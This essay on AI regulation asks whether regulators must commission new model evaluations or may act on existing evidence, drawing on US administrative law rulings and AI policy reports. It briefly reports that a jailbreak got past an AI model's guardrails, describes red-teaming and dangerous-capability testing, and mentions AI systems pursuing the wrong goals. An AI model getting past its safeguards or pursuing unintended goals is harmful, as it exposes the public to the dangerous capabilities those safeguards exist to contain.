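# Must Regulators Commission New AI Evaluations, or May They Act on Existing Evidence?

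## What regulators must decide, and what counts as evidence

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. Officials therefore have to judge what a particular model can do, but they rarely have a complete and current test of it. They have older tests, the developer's own account, incident reports, published research and expert opinion. Whether they may act on this evidence or must first obtain a new test is a question of administrative law as much as AI policy, and one of the clearest rulings on it concerns the ownership of television stations and newspapers.

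Suppose a regulator is considering whether to restrict a new AI model. It has six-month-old test results for the model's predecessor and the developer's own report on the new model. An independent laboratory could test the new model, but that would take three months. Restricting the model now might penalise the developer for the faults of an older product, while waiting might leave people using a dangerous model for those three months.

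The US government faced a rougher version of this choice in June 2026. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the Department of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter on June 12, requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for its customers. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a "trusted partner" reported a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut*, the company said the demonstrations it reviewed showed only a few minor,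 previously known weaknesses, and complained that officials had given no detailed explanation. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after about two weeks in which, by the Commerce Secretary's account, officials worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. So the government restricted the models first and did much of its analysis afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that was right, because the risks the two sides worked on were not disclosed.

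### Four duties

People who say a regulator "needs evidence" before it acts can mean any of four different obligations, and arguments about AI regulation often switch between them.

The least demanding duty is to search for evidence that already exists. In the example, the regulator would look for published research on the new model, ask other governments whether they have tested it, and check whether anyone has reported trouble with it. That might take days. A duty to answer evidence arises when someone else submits it. If the developer submits a study showing that the new model is safer than its predecessor, the regulator has to read the study and explain why it does or does not change the decision, but need not agree with it.

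A duty to commission is much heavier, because the regulator must run, pay for or order a new study before it acts. In the example, that means waiting the three months. Finally, a law may make the developer produce the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions risk-management schemes that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model.

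Commissioning a study and demanding one from the developer can lead to the same test, perhaps by the same laboratory, but they differ in whether the model is available while the test is under way. A regulator with a duty to commission cannot act until the results arrive, so the model stays in use, whereas a rule that the developer must show safety before release keeps it off the market until then. Someone who argues that "more testing" should come before a decision has therefore not yet said who should bear the burden of the delay.

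### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

The new test in the example would be a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the same assessment, calls these "harmful capability evaluations".

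A typical evaluation starts from a threat model, which is a detailed account of how a harm could come about, including who the attacker is, what steps the attack involves, and which of them the attacker could not manage alone. The testers turn those steps into questions or practical tasks, give them to the model, and compare its performance with a baseline such as the score of human specialists. They may also use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker and adapt their approach to the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, includes a comparison with specialists in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. This result is striking evidence of the model's knowledge, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use o3 to produce a virus, since laboratory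 work also takes materials and manual skill.

Evaluations are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A regulator that waits three months for an independent test may also get an inconclusive result, and would then still have to decide under uncertainty.

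A regulator also has to know which question a test was meant to answer. Testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed is different from testing whether someone can get past them. The dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about safeguards. Anthropic had itself limited the first release of Mythos because of the model's ability to exploit security flaws, and the two sides disagreed about how far a jailbreak gave ordinary users access to that ability.

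Developers run most of these tests on their own models and publish the results in system cards or model cards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, as do contractors, the private firms and non-profits that a developer or a government hires. Who does the testing matters because developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never reaches outsiders. Developers also lose money when a release is delayed. Outside testers have less at stake in the result and sometimes find things that the company's staff missed, but they often have limited access to the model. If a red team with little access or time finds nothing, that does not show that the risk is low. So for the regulator in the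 example, an independent test is worth three months only if the laboratory gets enough access to learn something that the developer's report leaves out.

Two other kinds of evidence, incident reports and expert forecasts, are often confused with evaluations. An incident report documents a case in which developing or deploying an AI system caused harm, directly or indirectly. Its great advantage is that it describes real events rather than test conditions, but it arrives after the harm, and a new model may have no incident reports. An expert forecast is a judgment about what will happen, based on past and present data. Some forecasters work alone, while others join a panel that answers several rounds of questionnaires, a technique called the Delphi method. Forecasts can cover models that nobody has tested or even built, but a regulator cannot check a forecast the way it can check a test result,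 by rerunning the test.

All of these count as existing evidence if they are on hand when the regulator decides. Bommasani and colleagues defend a broad definition. They point out that medicine has mature methods, so regulators can often insist on randomised trials, whereas the science of AI evaluation is too young for any single method to be the standard. They would count simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms. For example, they say nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. This shows that there can be evidence of a risk before any harm occurs, but the example is a little too easy, because well-tested physics supports that prediction and nothing comparable supports most predictions about AI.

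The same authors recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other earlier technology. Anthropic argued along these lines in June 2026 when it said that other publicly available models could find the same weaknesses without any jailbreak. If marginal risk is the right measure, even a recent test of one model alone is not enough, because the regulator also needs to know what the alternatives can do.

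### Legislatures, agencies and courts

How much evidence a public body needs also depends on what kind of body it is. A legislature may act on a prediction. If its members believe that next year's models will help people make pathogens, they can pass a law this year, and they owe an explanation mainly to voters. An American court reviewing the law will usually ask whether it is constitutional, not whether the legislators studied the subject first, though judges look more closely at laws that burden speech or another protected right.

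An agency has only the powers that a legislature has given it, and the people it regulates can usually challenge its decisions in court. It may make predictions, but it has to show how it got from the evidence to the prediction. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, tried repeatedly from 2002 to change its limits on who may own television stations, radio stations and newspapers, and for 17 years a federal appeals court rejected its efforts. Congress could have changed the same limits by passing a statute.

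In such cases, US courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, which asks whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. The test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The FCC's dispute ended at the Supreme Court in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Prometheus Radio Project et al* (2021). The justices described the standard as deferential, saying that an agency must act reasonably and explain itself reasonably, and that judges may not substitute their own policy preferences for the agency's. Advocacy groups had argued that the FCC relaxed its media ownership limits on the basis of poor data about the effect on minority and female ownership. The appeals court agreed and told the agency to establish the effect, "whether through new empirical research or an in-depth theoretical analysis".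 The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The FCC had admitted the gaps in its data and had asked the public for better data several times. It had also considered two studies that a campaign group submitted, but interpreted them differently from the group. The Court found this sufficient because the Act "imposes no general obligation on agencies to conduct or commission" their own studies.

The justices found only that agencies have no "general" duty to commission studies, and they observed that no other statute required the FCC to carry one out, so Congress can still write such a duty into the law on a particular subject. The ruling also does not excuse an agency that ignores the evidence it has. In the running example, a US agency under this standard would have to admit that its tests are six months old and concern a different model, explain why they still bear on the new one, and address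 the developer's report. If it had never asked anyone for newer results, its position would be weaker than the FCC's, because the justices relied on the FCC's repeated requests.

Some statutes also require an agency to use the best available science, meaning the best evidence that exists when it decides. The Endangered Species Act applies a version of this standard to decisions about which species to protect. The agency must prefer better available evidence to worse, but the evidence need not reach a minimum quality. In the example, the regulator could not rely on the predecessor's results if somebody had already published a sound test of the new model. Courts have ruled on whether the standard also requires an agency to commission new studies, though in disputes that did not involve AI.

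### The evidence dilemma

Even where the law lets regulators act on incomplete evidence, doing so may be unwise. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers who act too early risk interventions that are "ineffective or even harmful" and that may become entrenched. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The 2025 edition of their report was milder about early action, saying that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but starker about delay, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible.

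Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policy, and the dilemma does not by itself favour either side. Its difficulty depends on what the regulator can undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did within days of releasing Fable 5, so a regulator that waits can still restrict the model later, although it cannot reverse harm done in the interval. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, cannot recall them because anyone can copy them, so a regulator that waits three months may lose the chance to act at all. Early measures also differ in how much they burden a developer, from a request for information, which takes little work to answer, to a ban, which can remove a product from the market. It is therefore reasonable to set a different evidentiary threshold, or required level of proof, for each measure, with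 a higher one for a ban than for a request for documents.

There are three main views of what the regulator in the example should do. The first is that it may act on the available evidence, so long as it looks for what exists, answers what others submit and explains its reasoning. The second is that it must obtain new evidence first, because old tests of another model and a company's account of itself are too weak a basis for restricting anyone. The third is that it may adopt a provisional measure now and bind itself to gather more evidence and review the measure. This last view draws support from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

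## The case for acting on the evidence available

A US regulator that restricts an AI model based on existing tests can expect a lawsuit, and the developer will probably argue that the regulator should have studied the model first. Such arguments often fail. Judges have rejected them in disputes about television stations, leaded petrol, nuclear waste and a rare fish, and in a dispute about drinking water they faulted an agency for waiting.

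### What the FCC did not know

The FCC had thin evidence on one important question when it won the *Prometheus* case at the U.S. Supreme Court in 2021. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the agency to review its ownership rules every four years and to repeal or modify any that no longer serve the public interest. In 2016 the FCC kept the rules with minor changes. In 2017, under a new chair, it repealed two rules limiting how far one company could combine newspapers, radio stations and television stations in the same market. It also modified a third, which limited how many local television stations a company could own. Its main reason was that cable television and the internet had given Americans many other sources of news.

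The FCC also considered whether the changes would reduce ownership by women and minorities. It had two data sets, which counted minority-owned outlets before and after the agency relaxed similar rules in the 1990s. The number dipped slightly and later rose. The FCC had admitted in 2016 that nothing showed the looser rules had caused the rise, and it had no data on female owners. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of a rule from everything else that changed in the same years. The American Statistical Association was among those who urged the justices to rule against the agency.

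Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, conceded that the data were far from perfect, but called this normal in agencies' daily work. The critics had no evidence better suited to the question. The two studies submitted to the FCC, both from the campaign group Free Press, linked earlier relaxations of the rules to falls in minority and female ownership. But the critics' lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the studies covered only past changes and did not estimate the effects of the new ones. The FCC could therefore make a "reasonable predictive judgment based on the evidence it had".

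So the lack of contrary evidence counted against opponents of the change. The same reasoning could help an AI regulator more than it helped the FCC. Campaign groups had no special access to data on who owns television stations, whereas a developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else. If the regulator asks the developer for newer test results and the developer sends none, a judge is unlikely to have much sympathy if it then complains that the regulator relied on old ones.

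However, the FCC's evidence was thin only on a side effect. Critics did not seriously dispute its main findings on competition, local coverage and viewpoint diversity. An AI regulator that restricts a model because it may be dangerous, but has little evidence of the danger, would lack support for its main reason for acting. The justices did not limit their reasoning to side effects, but a court could fairly find the AI regulator's decision less reasonable than the FCC's.

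The ruling also relies on *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not make agencies follow procedures that no statute requires. A court order to conduct new research would impose such a procedure. Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate opinion, arguing that the appeals court had no authority even to make the FCC consider minority and female ownership. Only Congress or the regulators themselves, then, could create a duty to commission studies of AI.

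The principle applies equally to regulation and deregulation. The FCC was removing limits, and the people who demanded more research wanted to keep them. An agency could rely on the same ruling to drop a safety rule for AI models on incomplete evidence that the rule was useless. The FCC reached opposite conclusions in 2016 and 2017 using much of the same data, which shows how little the evidence may constrain the result. People who like this principle when it allows a restriction should expect the next administration to use it to repeal that restriction.

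### What "available" means

Courts have repeatedly held that the best-available-science standard in some statutes does not require more research, relying on the word "available."

In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt* (2000), conservation groups challenged the Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to protect the Queen Charlotte goshawk, a forest hawk of south-eastern Alaska and western Canada. Nobody had a reliable count of the birds, and a trial judge ordered the Service to obtain one. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the order. The Endangered Species Act requires the Service to decide on the best data available, and the judges held that this wording does not require the government to conduct its own studies. The trial judge could ask only whether the refusal was reasonable on the existing evidence.

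The goshawk's defenders asked for more study because they expected a count to support them. A rule that lets an agency decide on thin evidence also lets it decide not to act. Applied to AI, the ruling would protect a regulator that restricted the new model without waiting for the three-month test, but it would also protect one that relied on the same earlier results to leave the model alone.

Another case from the same year supports acting more strongly, because the agency lost after trying to wait. Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a health goal for each contaminant it regulates, at a level where no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data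 pointing to a safe dose, and in such cases it assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk.

A panel of experts later concluded that chloroform causes cancer by damaging cells, which then multiply as the tissue repairs itself, and that low doses are therefore unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA accepted this in March 1998. It calculated that a goal of 600 parts per billion would protect people from cancer with a thousandfold margin, but proposed 300 because chloroform also harms the liver. In December, however, it set the goal at zero. It said it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning a long-held policy, and the board could not report before the rule's legal deadline.

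The chlorine industry sued the EPA and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000). Judge Stephen Williams wrote that the EPA could not set aside the best available evidence because later evidence might contradict it, "a possibility that will always be present". He added that the word "available" would make no sense if it meant "expected to be available at some future date". The EPA had also called the zero goal an interim decision, but the statute covered any agency action, interim or not.

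The judges did leave the EPA some room for caution. The agency's lawyer conceded that the science supported a goal between 70 and 300 parts per billion. The lower figure allowed for the possibility that people get more of their chloroform from sources other than water. The court said that this uncertainty might have justified choosing 70, but not a number outside the range. A regulator may therefore err on the side of safety within the range its evidence supports. A draft of the board's report came out on the day of the hearing, and it agreed with the expert panel.

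The chloroform ruling establishes that, under the wording of the Safe Drinking Water Act, an expected report does not justify an agency in acting against the findings it has. Agencies may still ask for advice. The EPA had already accepted the finding that it then declined to apply, and Congress had set a deadline. An agency with no conclusion and no deadline would have a much better excuse for waiting. A statute on AI would need similar wording before a developer or a safety group could use the ruling in the same way.

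### Deciding when the science is unsettled

In the goshawk case, a number was missing. More often an agency has plenty of studies that disagree, as with the Alabama sturgeon. Commercial fishermen caught an estimated 20,000 of these fish at the end of the nineteenth century, but there were eight confirmed catches in the 1990s. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed protecting the fish in 1993, withdrew the proposal because it was not sure that any were left, and declared the fish endangered in 2000. A coalition of businesses sued, arguing that the fish was a population of the common shovelnose sturgeon and not a separate species.

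The coalition's best evidence was genetic. Scientists often use a gene called cytochrome b to tell vertebrate species apart, and in these two fish it was almost identical. The Service itself used the gene in criminal cases to identify illegal caviar. Studies of other DNA did find differences, though one of them started with a single Alabama sturgeon and later added only two more. The Service explained that the two fish had probably separated within the past 10,000 years, too recently for cytochrome b to have changed much. It weighed the genetics together with anatomy and geography, and asked five outside experts for their views. All four who replied favoured protection, though one doubted whether the Alabama sturgeon was a full species. The fifth opposed protection at a public hearing.

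In *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition v. Kempthorne* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the agency's decision. The judges held that disagreement among specialists does not prevent an agency from deciding. They also found that the coalition had made a logical mistake by treating one test's failure to prove a difference between the fish as proof that they were the same.

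A developer might make this mistake by calling an AI model safe because no test has proved it dangerous, and a regulator might make it by calling the model dangerous because no test has proved it safe. The judges allowed an exception for an experiment that is certain to reveal a fact if the fact exists. So an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability is good evidence of safety to the extent that it would have found the capability if the model had it. Few existing evaluations would be certain to find it, but a thorough one that finds nothing still deserves more weight than a hurried one.

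Before the sturgeon case, Congress had tried requiring an additional analysis before a species could be protected, and it changed the law after decisions nearly stopped. When the Service declares a species endangered, it must also designate the species' critical habitat, which involves studying the economic effects. In 1978 Congress required the Service to propose both together. Over the next three years only one newly proposed species got through both processes, and in 1982 Congress largely separated them. The Service still had to designate the sturgeon's habitat within two years, and it failed to do so. The coalition asked the judges to cancel the fish's protection for that reason, but they refused because Congress had wanted species to receive protection even when the habitat work was late.

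#### Preventive rules

Whether sturgeon are a separate species is a question of existing fact, but AI regulators mostly have to judge risks of harm that has not happened. The leading case on judging such risks is *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol under a clause of the Clean Air Act covering fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Additive manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from exhaust fumes. That was close to impossible because people also absorbed lead from food, water and old paint, and no single study could isolate the share that came from cars.

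The full D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger is a risk of harm, so a statute about endangerment allows an agency to act before the harm occurs. He wrote that courts will not insist on rigorous proof of each step from cause to effect when a statute is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain because the science is new. The agency may combine studies that prove little individually, and may rely on trends and projections from theory. In 1977 Congress adopted much the same approach when it rewrote the clause to cover additives that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

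*Ethyl* is probably the most useful precedent for someone who wants to restrict an AI model before anyone has misused it. But the decision rested on a statute that authorises prevention, and courts applying other statutes have demanded more proof. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so judges now decide for themselves whether a law lets an agency act on a risk. They still defer to agencies' reasonable judgments about the evidence.

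#### Predictions at the frontier

That deference is greatest where the science is least certain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent repository existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent, noting that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainties. The Court wrote that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a passage the Eleventh Circuit later quoted in *Miccosukee Tribe of Indians of Florida v. United States* (2009).

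Courts defer to agencies when the science is uncertain, even though mistakes are most likely then, because judges are even less able than the agency to resolve a dispute among scientists. The same sentence limits this deference to predictions within the agency's "area of special expertise". Predictions about what an AI model will help people do are surely at the frontier of science, but an office with few AI specialists would have a weaker claim to deference than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had on nuclear waste. *Baltimore Gas* is another case in which deference helped the industry, because the assumption of no releases made it easier to license power stations.

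### Legislatures need even less

Under the US Constitution, Congress and state legislatures can usually pass economic laws without any evidence. *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a cable television law that required a local franchise for some satellite systems serving several buildings but not for others, depending on whether the buildings had a common owner. Operators who needed a franchise complained that the distinction had no factual basis. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Under rational-basis review, a law of this kind survives if anyone can think of a reasonable justification for it. Legislators may act on rational speculation without data, and challengers have to refute every conceivable justification.

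A law requiring developers to test their models would probably pass this review easily. The stricter treatment of laws that burden speech could still matter, because developers might argue that restricting the publication of a model's code or weights burdens speech.

Judges reviewing an agency look at the reasons it actually gave, so *Beach Communications* does not help an agency that acts under a statute. The FCC would have lost in 2021 if it had defended its ownership rules with reasons it only might have had.

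### What the agency still owes

An agency may act without a new study only if its decision meets certain conditions. Courts still apply the test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety. An agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. Good data is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

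Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service must also seek out and consider all existing scientific data, the Eleventh Circuit stated in the *Miccosukee* case. The dispute concerned gates through which army engineers release water into the Florida Everglades. Keeping the gates closed during the breeding season protected an endangered sparrow that nested below them, but water then backed up into the habitat of an endangered hawk, the snail kite. The Miccosukee Tribe, whose land was also affected, accused the Service of ignoring studies that showed the kite in steep decline.

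The judges examined each study. The Service had not used some of the annual reports on the kite, but it had used the latest, which contained the earlier data. It had also sent other scientists a report forecasting that the kite might vanish from Florida, and one of them said it had the highest ratio of speculation to data that he or she had ever seen. The Service had still kept some of the report's factual findings. The judges concluded that the Service had considered the basic data and that the Act did not require it to share every scientist's alarm.

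The Tribe also argued that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of the endangered species, quoting a congressional report about giving species "the benefit of the doubt". The judges were reluctant to treat those words as law and read them as a warning that an agency cannot use uncertain data as an excuse for neglecting its duties. Such a rule would not have settled much here, because an endangered bird could have been harmed whether the engineers opened the gates or closed them. AI regulators may face the same difficulty. A model that helps criminals find flaws in software may also help the software's owners repair them, in which case a regulator told to "err on the side of safety" would still not know what to do.

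### The species rulings of August 2025

The D.C. Circuit decided two more species cases in August 2025. The Fish and Wildlife Service won both, although it had kept strict protection for a bird in one and reduced protection for a beetle in the other.

The bird was the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird that the Service has treated as an endangered subspecies since 1995. In 2015 the biologist Robert Zink reanalysed other researchers' data and concluded that it was not a distinct subspecies, and several organisations then petitioned the Service to end its protection. Much of the dispute was about how the birds' genes and plumage change from north to south. If the change is gradual, the birds probably belong to one varied population, whereas an abrupt change at a boundary suggests a subspecies. Another biologist, Tad Theimer, found abrupt changes in the same kinds of data and published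 a reply.

The Service reviewed the literature, consulted experts and explained its choice in a 91-page report. It found that Zink had plotted the genetic data incorrectly. It considered both plumage analyses reasonable but preferred Theimer's, which used methods designed for this kind of question. The original birdsong data were no longer fully available, so the Service gave little weight to Zink's reanalysis and relied on the original study.

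In the D.C. Circuit's *New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), ranchers argued that this method could produce any answer, depending on which birds a researcher chose to include. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that the results of every empirical study depend on choices about data and design. Peer review and competing research expose bad choices, and the law also requires the agency to explain satisfactorily which studies are best. The court cited *Prometheus* for this standard and found that the Service had easily met it.

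This is directly relevant to AI because the results of AI evaluations depend at least as much on design. Two laboratories that test the same model may set different tasks, give the model different tools and reach different conclusions. Under the flycatcher ruling, a regulator would have to compare the two evaluations point by point and explain why it found one more convincing, but it would not need a third laboratory to settle the disagreement.

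A case about the American burying beetle tested how the court treats uncertain forecasts. The Service had listed the beetle as endangered in 1989, when scientists knew of only two populations. They later found more, and in 2020 the Service moved it to the less protected category of "threatened", which covers species likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Service's climate models suggested that rising temperatures would probably eliminate the beetle from the Southern Plains, which made up 59% of its range, between 2040 and 2069. The beetle is unlikely to survive where the summer maximum averages more than 95°F. In the largest southern area, 43% of the land was projected to exceed that temperature by 2039 under moderate greenhouse gas emissions, and 64% under high emissions.

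Conservationists argued that an animal facing this future was already endangered. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), a majority of the three-judge D.C. Circuit panel disagreed. Judge Patricia Millett acknowledged that the concern about timing was "not without reason", but wrote that Congress had left such close calls about uncertain data to the Service. The court had to decide only whether the Service's decision was reasonable when it was made, not whether a better one was possible. Judge Florence Pan dissented in part, arguing that the Service had not addressed evidence that the southern populations might weaken before 2030.

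The beetle case is weaker support for acting on existing evidence than it first appears. The conservationists did not dispute that the Service had used the best available data, so the judges ruled only on what the Service could infer from those data. The judges also took reassurance from the Act's requirement of a new review every five years, and from the fact that the Service had begun one in 2024, long before the predicted harm. A regulator could not offer a court the same reassurance if nobody will revisit its decision, or if the predicted harm could arrive within months.

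### The AI regulator in court

Suppose the regulator with the six-month-old tests is a US federal agency, and a statute lets it restrict AI models that pose a serious risk to public safety. It decides to restrict the new model without waiting three months for the independent laboratory, and the developer sues.

The developer's argument that the agency had to commission the test first would probably fail, unless the statute required one. If the statute called for the best available science, the goshawk and chloroform cases would also help the agency, because results from a test that nobody has run are not available. The agency would have more difficulty connecting its old results to the new model. If the predecessor came close to giving useful help with a cyberattack, and the successor is better at programming, it is reasonable to infer that the successor could give such help. But if the developer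 has since removed the relevant material from the training data, or added safeguards that the predecessor lacked, the agency has to address those changes too.

The agency's reply to the developer's report would be weak if it cited only the developer's financial interest. The agency would do better to identify specific weaknesses in the report, as the Service did with the flycatcher. For example, it could point out that the developer withheld the data behind its conclusions or tested the model without tools that attackers would use. If the agency found no weakness and simply preferred the older results, it would probably lose.

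The agency's evidence also has to support the particular restriction it chooses. Evidence that a model might help with cyberattacks could justify limiting access to its programming features, and perhaps setting that limit cautiously, but an agency that banned the model from every use would have to show how its evidence justified a ban that broad. If the independent results were due in two days rather than three months, the law might still permit the agency to act at once, but most people would think it foolish to do so.

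The Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would fit this doctrine poorly. Anthropic complained that officials had given no detailed explanation, and an agency that gives no reasons cannot claim to have acted reasonably on the evidence it had. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions the department makes under it from the usual Administrative Procedure Act review, so a court might never have required an explanation.

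The doctrine also applies only to US federal agencies. American states have their own administrative law, and whether a British or European regulator may act before it tests depends on its own statutes and courts. Even for a US agency, the cases settle only what the law allows, not whether the agency should wait for the new test.

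## The case for demanding new evidence first

Even if a regulator has the legal power to restrict an AI model on existing evidence, it may be wrong to use that power. People who hold this view usually want more than one extra laboratory test, because they believe that governments know too little about the dangers of AI to restrict it and that anyone proposing a restriction should first have to prove the danger. Some of them distrust forecasts of catastrophe, some doubt that AI adds much to older dangers, and others worry that a bad rule will be hard to repeal.

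### Forecasts that nobody can check

The best-known sceptics about forecasts are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University. In July 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because a forecaster puts the risk of human extinction at 10% must therefore be able to explain to the public how the forecaster reached that figure.

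Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, which nobody has seen land, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency changes with size. No theory of that quality connects progress in AI to extinction, so estimates rest on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters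 gave figures close to zero.

A good track record does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and a rival does the same but never goes below 1%. The rival overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, but such dangers almost never materialise, so the error hardly affects the rival's score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to be ahead. Someone who has predicted elections well may therefore be far off about the risk of extinction without their record showing it.

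This is a good argument against banning a technology because of a forecast of extinction. It has less force against the regulator with six-month-old tests, who is asking whether a model can help with a cyberattack and has results that other people could check. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of narrower events, such as a model's score on a benchmark, though they warn that benchmark scores predict real-world effects poorly.

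The law professor Matthew Tokson answered them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on the legal website Lawfare. He points out that their principle would invalidate many existing laws, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind most laws. Governments have also acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Where a technology carries a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks rough estimates are possible. For AI to cause human extinction, someone would have to build a system more capable than people, its goals would have to conflict with ours, and it would have to destroy us. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step separately, using history as some guide, and multiply the probabilities.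 For example, existing AI systems have pursued the wrong goals, and capable species have wiped out weaker ones.

Multiplying the probabilities does not remove the uncertainty, however. If the probability of each of three steps could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, their product could be between 0.1% and 73%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In a large survey that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded. And maximin gives no answer if regulation could also lead to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could, because they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction.

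But Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be very confident of that if the risk is as hard to estimate as they say, as a reader commented under their essay. The disagreement is about which side should lose when nobody has a reliable estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. That seems right for a ban on a model, but it is a poor reason not to ask a developer for its test results, because asking doesn't limit anyone's freedom very much.

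### What AI adds to existing dangers

Measuring the danger that AI adds, called marginal risk, requires a comparison. Researchers could give one group of beginners the model and another a search engine, then set both a task that a real attacker would face. If 23% of the model group and 20% of the search-engine group succeed, the model adds three percentage points on that task. Someone who tested only the model group would report 23%, far more than the model added.

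Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wrote that governments "should only depart from the existing regulatory regime" once they understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computer systems. Existing law already covers every computer system, and he argues that rules aimed at the wrong problem waste effort and can weaken security, as he thinks back doors in encryption would. He also cites false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since deployed much more powerful models with little effect on security threats. Others predicted that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado says he saw no meaningful example.

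These cases are a fair warning against panic, but they are weak evidence about later models, since a model can be harmless because it is not yet capable enough. Casado was writing sixteen months before Anthropic unveiled Mythos. At a conference in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he also said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead.

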